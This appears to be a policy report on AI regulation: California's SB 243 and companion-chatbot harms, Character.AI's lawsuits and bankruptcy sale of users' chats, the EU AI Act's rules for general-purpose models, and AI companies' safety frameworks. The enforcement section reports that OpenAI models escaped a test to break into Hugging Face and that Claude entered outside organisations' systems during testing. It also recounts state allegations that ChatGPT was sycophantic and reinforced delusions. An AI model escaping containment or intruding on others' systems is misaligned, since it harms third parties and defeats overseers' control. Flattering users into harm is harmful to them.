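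But the legislature could not help the children who had already been hurt, and it had to regulate products that people depended on. Changing a companion chatbot may disrupt what a user experiences as a friendship. If legislators had required age checks before Character.AI launched, few teenagers would have formed relationships with its chatbots that later rules could disrupt.

Acting late still produced a weak compromise. The September 2025 amendments came after months of publicity about deaths, when public sympathy for stricter rules was presumably strong. Having identified victims helped get a law passed, but the industry still had more influence over its details than campaigners wanted.

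### Whether the duties work

The first official figures are due in July 2027, more than four years after the first publicised death. Companies must then report how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, the chatbot had more users, or the company had become better at noticing distress. The July draft would have required companies to count how often a chatbot, rather than the user, brought up suicide. That figure would have been easier to interpret because it measures a failure of the product.

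The law requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods". The Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* points out that the law gives no guidance on what these are. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for similar users.

The three-hour reminder looks weak even as written. The average Character.AI user spent around two hours a day on the service, according to a figure in the committee's analysis. Someone who used it for two hours straight would never see a reminder. The heaviest users, who may be most at risk, would see one, but SB 243 contains no evidence that it would persuade them to stop.

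Character.AI's own decision to end open-ended chat for minors was a much bigger change than anything in SB 243. The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It made the change soon after California passed the law, but it was also facing lawsuits and bad publicity, so it is impossible to say how much the law influenced the decision.

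### Whether existing law was enough

A defender of waiting could argue that existing law applied to Character.AI from its first day. Companies have long had to compensate people they injure through carelessness or defective products, and consumer law forbids them to deceive customers. On this view, the courts could work out what the law required without a legislature having to guess.

The Florida ruling of May 2025 gives this argument considerable support. The judge allowed Garcia's claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive practices to proceed, and dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The judge let Garcia treat the app as a product in claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not in claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The judge also allowed claims against Google, which had supplied computing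 services and, according to Garcia, some of the underlying technology.

The judge left the free-speech question open. Character Technologies had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. The judge was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that such words are speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the analysis cursory. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that early victories like this one may give families false hope, but suggests that such lawsuits could instead overwhelm the AI industry.

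No court answered the question in Garcia's case. ABC 17 News reported that in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with her and families in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. The families avoided the strain and uncertainty of a trial, but other parents and companies learned nothing about what the law requires. TechNet had complained during the debate on SB 243 that private lawsuits tend to end in secret settlements, though it concluded that the attorney general should enforce the law.

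Even a clear victory for Garcia might have been a poor substitute for a statute, because a jury can find a product defective but does not write a protocol for other companies to follow. Some legal scholars also think courts should be cautious about liability for AI. John McGinnis of Northwestern University, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), opposes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. He argues that courts see the person who was hurt but not the people an AI system helped, so they may discourage useful products.

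State attorneys general are applying older laws to chatbots. On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states allege OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled the public about its safety. The states want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), first published in the technology newsletter Platformer.

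OpenAI responded that it had built parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users, and that it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". That request is self-interested, coming from a defendant, but lawsuits do have a real weakness here. If the states win, a court may order OpenAI to change ChatGPT while its competitors carry on as before.

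Although the states are suing over present harm, some of their demands concern future capabilities. The states ask the courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who hears evidence about teenagers and chatbots will be in a poor position to rule on that request, since neither side's witnesses need to know much about self-improving models.

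The reply that existing law applied is therefore right about remedies but much less convincing about prevention. Companies did not know in advance which precautions a court would require, and families could sue only after a child had been hurt. Even when a claim succeeds, the family is compensated only if the company still has money to pay.

### The bankruptcy and the users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and attributed its failure to high development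 costs. The failure therefore can't be attributed to lawsuits alone.

The five families had agreed to settle nine months earlier. People who had not yet sued and states with their own complaints, such as Kentucky, were in a worse position. The company planned to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The buyer in such a sale takes the business without most of its old debts, and anyone the company owes must seek payment from the proceeds.

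Those proceeds are small. At the auction in December, an investment vehicle called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition offered $24.7 million in cash, plus other consideration, for the platform, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and other assets. The two offers total $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts even before any new injury claims. A claimant might still be able to sue Google, but would have to prove that Google shared responsibility.

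The sale also created a harm that SB 243 had not addressed. The law specifies in detail what a chatbot must tell its users, but it does not cover what a company may do with the information users share. Garcia (2025) had warned in her Senate testimony that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids", and a year later those records were among a bankrupt company's assets.

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set. By late November, 41 states and the District were opposing the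 sale of the chats.

The attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The company had also tried to hide who was behind Smirks and Pangs. The judge let the bid open the auction only if the company named the bid's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

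The company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform at auction, including the brand, the apps, the AI models and some other assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, said the new owners were committed to upholding the company's safety standards. A rule that kept minors' accounts out of such a sale might protect fewer people than it appeared to. If it went by current age, it would miss many conversations that people had as children, because someone who joined at 16 in 2023 is now an adult.

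The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December to decide whether to approve the sales. A limit on how long companies may keep children's chats would have been easy for Character.AI to follow in 2022, when it had hardly any. By 2026 the company had millions of such chats, and its creditors stood to gain from their sale.

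## The EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models

California's legislators wrote SB 243 for chatbots that were already on sale. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, had proposed a more ambitious law, an AI Act meant to cover almost every sector and still make sense as the technology changed. Within three years, legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models, which the proposal had not mentioned.

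EU officials describe laws of this kind as "future-proof". In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) identify technology neutrality as the main tool for this, which means regulating the uses and effects of technologies without singling out any one of them. A neutral law should not need rewriting when engineers invent a new method, but the AI Act needed rewriting before it passed.

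### A law that sorted AI by its use

The 2021 proposal banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It classed others as high-risk, including choosing job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Companies that supplied AI for those purposes would have to manage its risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. People would have to be told when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Most other AI would carry no new duties.

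The proposal let the Commission add high-risk uses later without a new law, provided that they fell within eight listed areas, such as education and policing. This allowed for new uses of AI, but the drafters had not planned for general-purpose models, which have no particular use.

Suppose a small company built a tool for screening job applications on another firm's language model. Under the proposal, the small company would have had to account for training data it had never seen and correct faults in a model it could not change. The model's developer could have done both, but had no duty to because it had not designed the model for hiring.

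Governments noticed this gap before most of the public had heard of language models. In late 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the talks among national governments, proposed largely exempting general-purpose systems. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed giving them duties. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed on a common position. They wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later. That delay became much harder to defend because millions of people were soon using ChatGPT while its legal treatment remained unsettled.

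### The dispute over general-purpose models

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Parliament wanted every developer of a "foundation model", its term for a general-purpose model, to reduce foreseeable risks, test the model and register it in an EU database. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they used in training.

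The Parliament, the governments and the Commission then had to agree on one text. Other groups lobbied all three.

| Group | What it wanted | What the final law gave it |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Binding duties for all developers, including risk reduction | Binding duties for all, but risk reduction only for the most capable models |
| European Commission | Extra duties for the most powerful models only | Two levels of duty, which the Commission itself enforces |
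| France, Germany and Italy | Codes of conduct for developers, with no penalties at first | A voluntary code, but with legal duties and fines behind it |
| Start-ups that train models | Few duties, so that they could catch up with American rivals | Light duties for smaller models and exemptions for open-source ones |
| Start-ups that build on other firms' models | Information from developers, and a fair share of the responsibility | A right to technical information about the model |
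| Large US developers | Responsibility for whoever puts a model to a high-risk use | Duties on the models as well as on their uses |
| Rights-holders | Disclosure of the works used in training, and consent or payment | A public summary of training data and a duty to have a copyright policy |
| Civil society groups | Duties for all general-purpose models, with independent checks | Duties for all, but developers do most of the checking |

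OpenAI had taken the large developers' side of this argument early. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which *TIME* later published, it argued that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

France, Germany and Italy nearly blocked the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models. In November 2023 they circulated a paper that called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", and talks with the Parliament broke down. They argued that risks arise when people apply a model, so the law should regulate applications. Risk often does depend on the application, since the same model can write a birthday poem or reject a loan. But some dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, come with the model itself. Regulating only applications handles these poorly, because every company that uses the model would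 have to guard against them separately and few would know how.

The three governments also had companies to protect. France had Mistral AI, founded that spring, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it while arguing against strict rules. In February 2024, weeks after governments had endorsed the compromise, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that the concessions they had made for European independence had benefited an American company. The partnership weakens the case that light rules would keep Europe's developers independent, though it does not prove that the argument about applications was wrong.

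Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. The Parliament got duties written into law, and the three governments got a code of practice that companies could use to show they were meeting those duties. The compromise worked largely because it divided the models into two groups. This let legislators who feared catastrophe impose demanding duties on a few very large models while sparing nearly everyone else, including the European start-ups that other legislators wanted to protect.

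### The two levels of duty

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language or turn text into images or video.

Every provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
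- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used in training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, on the theory that anyone can examine a published model. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced models and to possible widespread harm, for instance to public health or security.

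A provider of a model with systemic risk has four more duties. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and protect the model and the computers that hold it from theft and attack.

These duties began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission could not investigate a breach, order a correction or impose a fine, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The delay gave companies time to prepare and the AI Office time to hire, but it also meant that a provider that ignored the law risked little beyond its reputation.

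### The threshold of 10^25 FLOP

The Act's extra duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Legislators had no agreed test for this in 2023, so they wrote in a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can estimate the figure before training begins. For most language models, a good approximation is

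training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the words, or pieces of words, that it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it takes 1.02 × 10^25, just over. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the line or will cross it.

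Training on this scale is also hard to do by accident. If each of 10,000 chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the threshold takes 29 days. Small companies and universities can therefore usually tell that the extra duties don't apply to them. The amount of computation also doesn't depend on how a model behaves during a test.

Someone still has to report the figure truthfully. In an open letter to EU leaders, three policy groups, including Pour Demain, complain that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk.

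The 10^25 threshold becomes outdated because the legal definition refers to "the most advanced models", which change every few months, while the number has stayed the same since 2023. At that time, observers thought only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had crossed it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models that had. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At the lower rate, leading models use 64 times as much compute after three years, so a model that barely passes the threshold is far behind them. Its developer may then be doing expensive safety work on a model that adds little to the danger.

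Models can also become dangerous below the threshold as developers learn to get more from each operation. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold, yet it competed with some models well above the threshold. In 2024, Epoch researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that pace held, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP three years later. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a model use more compute on each question after release, and the Act's measure does not count that later compute.

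No single new threshold would fix both problems. Raising it would exempt models that have fallen behind, but it would also exempt more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would have the opposite effects.

The Act deals with this in three ways. The Commission can change the threshold, or add other measures such as test scores, through a "delegated act", a rule that takes effect unless the Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. And a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risk.

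Designation depends on someone noticing the model. The Act gives part of that job to a Scientific Panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office to a risk. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to its release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so the panel could not issue alerts during the first ten months of the new duties.

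### Drafting the code of practice

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Legislators left the details to a code of practice, which experts could write faster and revise more easily than a parliament could. Signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must convince the AI Office by other means. This arrangement differs from the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, because the Act's duties bind companies whether or not they sign.

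The AI Office began the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with a meeting of nearly 1,000 participants, including model developers, companies that use models, industry associations, rights-holders, civil society groups and academics. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio and Rishi Bommasani, wrote the drafts. They ran four working groups, on transparency and copyright, on identifying and assessing systemic risks, on technical ways to reduce those risks, and on how companies should govern themselves. After each draft, participants could send written comments and attend meetings.

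Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office defended these workshops by saying that the code would apply to the providers. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, objected in April 2025 that big technology companies had privileged access, while civil society groups had little chance to speak in crowded online meetings.

| Version | Date | Main features |
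|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Broad commitments and a list of systemic risks that included large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | More detailed measures, with indicators of whether a company was meeting them |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | A shorter text, with four risks that every provider had to assess and an optional list of others |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |

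The fiercest disagreement during drafting was over which risks providers must assess. The third draft required four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It moved discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights onto an optional list. Civil society groups protested that this demoted the harms people were already suffering. Reporters Without Borders left the process, saying that the code did nothing to protect access to reliable information. The final code keeps the four compulsory risks, but providers must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights.

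The private workshops may have led to the shorter list of risks, which suited developers because each risk on it means more tests. But people who worry most about catastrophe also had reason to prefer a shorter list, and several of the chairs came from that field. Despite companies' resistance, the final code still calls for outside evaluators to examine many of the riskiest models before release.

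Rights-holders said that successive drafts had weakened the copyright commitments by asking only for reasonable efforts, and a large coalition of creators' organisations rejected the final version. Meta, by contrast, had called the draft requirements "unworkable". In early July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The United States government had also lobbied against the code. The chairs finished the code ten weeks after the legal deadline and only three weeks before the duties began.

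The safety chapter turns the Act's general duties into a procedure, based partly on safety frameworks that several companies had already written. Under it, each provider states in advance what levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them. Before release, the provider sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks. After a serious incident, it has between two and 15 days to send a first report, depending on the harm. The limit for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, close to the three days in the invented bill of 2023.

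About two dozen companies had signed the code by the time the duties began, including most of the leading Western developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, as did Mistral, which had campaigned against strict rules and had asked for a pause only weeks earlier. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer signed.

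### A survey of what experts wanted and expected

Ojanen and colleagues surveyed European specialists in mid-2024, after the law had passed but before drafting of the code began. They used a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds meant to bring out disagreements among experts, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey is meant to reach a consensus. They invited 203 people, of whom 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so 29 people took part in all. Most were academics, EU officials, or staff of think tanks and charities. Two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second.

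In the first round, 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. In the second, 84% rated adequate resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important to keeping the AI Act up to date, and 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, including codes of practice for general-purpose models. Each percentage comes from about 20 answers, so one changed answer would move it by about five points.

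The experts consistently wanted things they did not expect to happen. Asked about strong global institutions for AI existing by 2030, 86% called this desirable but only 28% thought it likely. Almost half wanted safety concerns to lead to severe restrictions on ever larger models, but 82% thought this unlikely or were neutral about its likelihood. They also favoured more citizen participation but doubted it would happen, and it came last when an earlier question required them to rank priorities.

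Ojanen and colleagues call this a gap between desirability and probability. They trace much of it to the belief that countries are in a race to build AI, which makes the policies experts like best look like ways to lose. Slow democratic lawmaking widens the gap. One respondent pointed out that the AI Act took years to draft and still struck many people as rushed. A government that reads such a survey could make the gap worse by dropping a policy because experts think it unlikely, when they think so mainly because they don't expect governments to try it.

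The finding on self-regulation should be read with caution, because the question grouped the code with technical standards and conformity assessments and called all of them self-regulation. Respondents had not seen a code backed by legal duties, because nobody had written one yet. The researchers acknowledge that a panel with more people from industry would probably have been less hostile to self-regulation.

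They conclude more broadly that a law's durability depends more on enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The panel ranked enforcement resources first, followed by the power to amend the law through measures such as delegated acts. A technology-neutral definition of AI scored lower, and regulatory sandboxes came last. But scope seems unimportant only when it is already roughly right, and these experts were judging the law just after legislators had closed its largest gap. The 2021 proposal set no duties for general-purpose models, so even a bigger AI Office could have done nothing about them.

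### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Political support for the Act weakened soon after it passed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU technology law and help European companies compete. Businesses had complained that the technical standards they needed for high-risk AI were not ready, while civil society groups feared that simplification would become deregulation.

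The proposal would have let the rules for high-risk systems start as late as December 2027, depending on when the standards were available. The final version set fixed dates, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them along with a new ban.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
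| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The ban responded to harm that had already happened. In January 2026 the Commission had opened an investigation into X, under a different law, after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Legislators added the ban quickly, while delaying the part of the Act based on forecasts about high-risk uses.

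Ojanen and colleagues had warned that the Omnibus might take away tools that authorities needed to keep the Act up to date, but this did not happen for general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* observed, while the talks were still under way, that delaying the high-risk rules would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over developers. Oddly, the chapter on these models, which legislators added in a hurry, is in force, while the high-risk rules at the centre of the 2021 proposal will start more than six and a half years after the Commission wrote them.

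### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered three outside organisations' systems during tests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act, which is consistent with Benifei's complaint if the notice came after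 the post.

On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright, because many had published little or nothing about their training data. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

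The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's breaches. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November it was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

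Early legislation saved time here. The Commission was asking questions with legal force about a month after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas California had to write its law on companion chatbots after the harm had come to light. How much the Commission can do with the answers depends partly on resources, which Ojanen's panel ranked first. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety. Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. It campaigns for strict enforcement, so it could be expected to recommend a high number, but 40 people still seems few for questioning more than 30 companies and testing the world's most complex models.

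It is unclear whether the Act covers unreleased models, and more staff would not resolve that. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that legislators had a finished product in mind and left a gap around unreleased models. If a model is never sold in the EU, its developer may have no duty to assess it, no matter how much damage it does from inside the laboratory.

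The Commission can reasonably reply that the Act tells providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duty covered only what happens after release. This argument is strongest for a model that a company later puts on the market, because the company then plainly becomes its provider and has to account for how it was developed. It is weaker for a model used only inside the company, and no court has ruled on either case.

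In 2023, legislators closed one gap by regulating models as well as uses, but they still assumed that a model becomes dangerous when it is released. That assumption was natural when the main worry was what millions of users might do with a chatbot. It fits less well when a model can break into another company's systems before it is released.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. People familiar with the matter thought the breaches might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

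## Safety commitments that AI companies write for themselves

Much of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice comes from frameworks that AI companies had already written. These frameworks consist largely of commitments to take a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic published one of the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

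People who disagree about whether a danger will ever arrive can still agree on what a company should do if it does. An executive who doubts that a model will ever help someone build a biological weapon can sign such a promise and expect never to have to act on it. Like the fourteen-day limit on embryo research, the promise is easy to keep while the capability is far away and becomes harder to keep as models approach the threshold.

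### One commitment, step by step

A conditional commitment names a capability, a test for it and the precautions that must follow. One of the most important in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) concerns AI that does AI research. The capability is fully automating, or dramatically speeding up, the work of large, top-tier research teams. Anthropic worries about this because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive sooner.

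Anthropic will consider the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, the company sees AI capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did without much help from AI, automated research plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to speed up progress further.

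"Twice as fast" means two years' progress in one. If developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power each year and a factor of 3 from better methods, a normal year's progress is

3 × 3 = 9,

and a year at double speed is 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not necessarily achieve this, because research also depends on computing power.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue much stronger security, keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results with at least one outside review. Anthropic also describes a tougher standard, under which a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a hostile state or its own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. It recommends this standard to the industry but does not promise to meet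 it unilaterally.

Deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold took a lot of judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told investors in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the company's research is heading. Still, an informed reader could date the crossing to either July or November.

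Uncertainty alone can also trigger a commitment. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates that conclusion to the previous night. "Critical" is the top level in the company's framework and calls for safeguards during a model's development as well as before its release.

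### Who decides and who checks

The table compares Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | Internal governance councils |
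| Who checks | Staff, an outside reviewer in some cases, and a yearly outside review of procedures | The internal safety group, and outside testers when OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Staff, and outside experts when the company thinks it appropriate |
| What permits an exception | The industry-wide standard binds Anthropic only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong protections | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | The company may take into account whether other developers adopt similar protections |

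At all three companies, employees or board members make the decision. Anthropic goes furthest in involving others. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors.

Anthropic must also get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The trust approves the reviewer. These are promises about procedure, so outsiders can check them more easily than a promise that risks will be low.

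### How the promises changed as models improved

Anthropic publishes every version of its policy and a log of the changes, which makes it the easiest of the three to follow.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause development if it cannot put adequate safeguards in place before a model reaches the next level |
| October 2024 | It keeps that promise and adds a threshold for AI research, but doubles the longest interval between full tests to six months and no longer names the tests in advance |
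| March 2025 | It drops a promise to define the tests for the next level before reaching the current one |
| May 2025 | It excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its stricter security standard must stop |
| February 2026 | It separates its own plans from recommendations for the industry, and no longer promises to pause whatever its rivals do |
| April 2026 | It gives the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
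| July 2026 | It specifies that the automated research threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making progress much faster than it would otherwise be |

Several of the changes came shortly before they would have mattered. The insider exclusion took effect eight days before Anthropic released its first model under the stricter security standard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the AI research threshold then in force, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it wanted. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July revision took effect a week before the date of the models that METR later thought might have crossed the threshold.

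Anthropic gave reasons for each change. It argued that few employees could steal a model, so excluding insiders hardly affected the risk the standard addressed. It also said that the automated research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize" and that a steady pace gave less reason to expect runaway acceleration. These reasons may be sound, but Anthropic had an interest in accepting them.

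When OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025, it dropped mass manipulation as a category of critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies had presumably read much the same research, so knowledge alone does not explain why they moved in opposite directions. A critical post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised OpenAI's new version for covering misbehaviour by models that the company uses internally. But it objected that the framework did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

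### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI's 2025 revision also let it "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has done this, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

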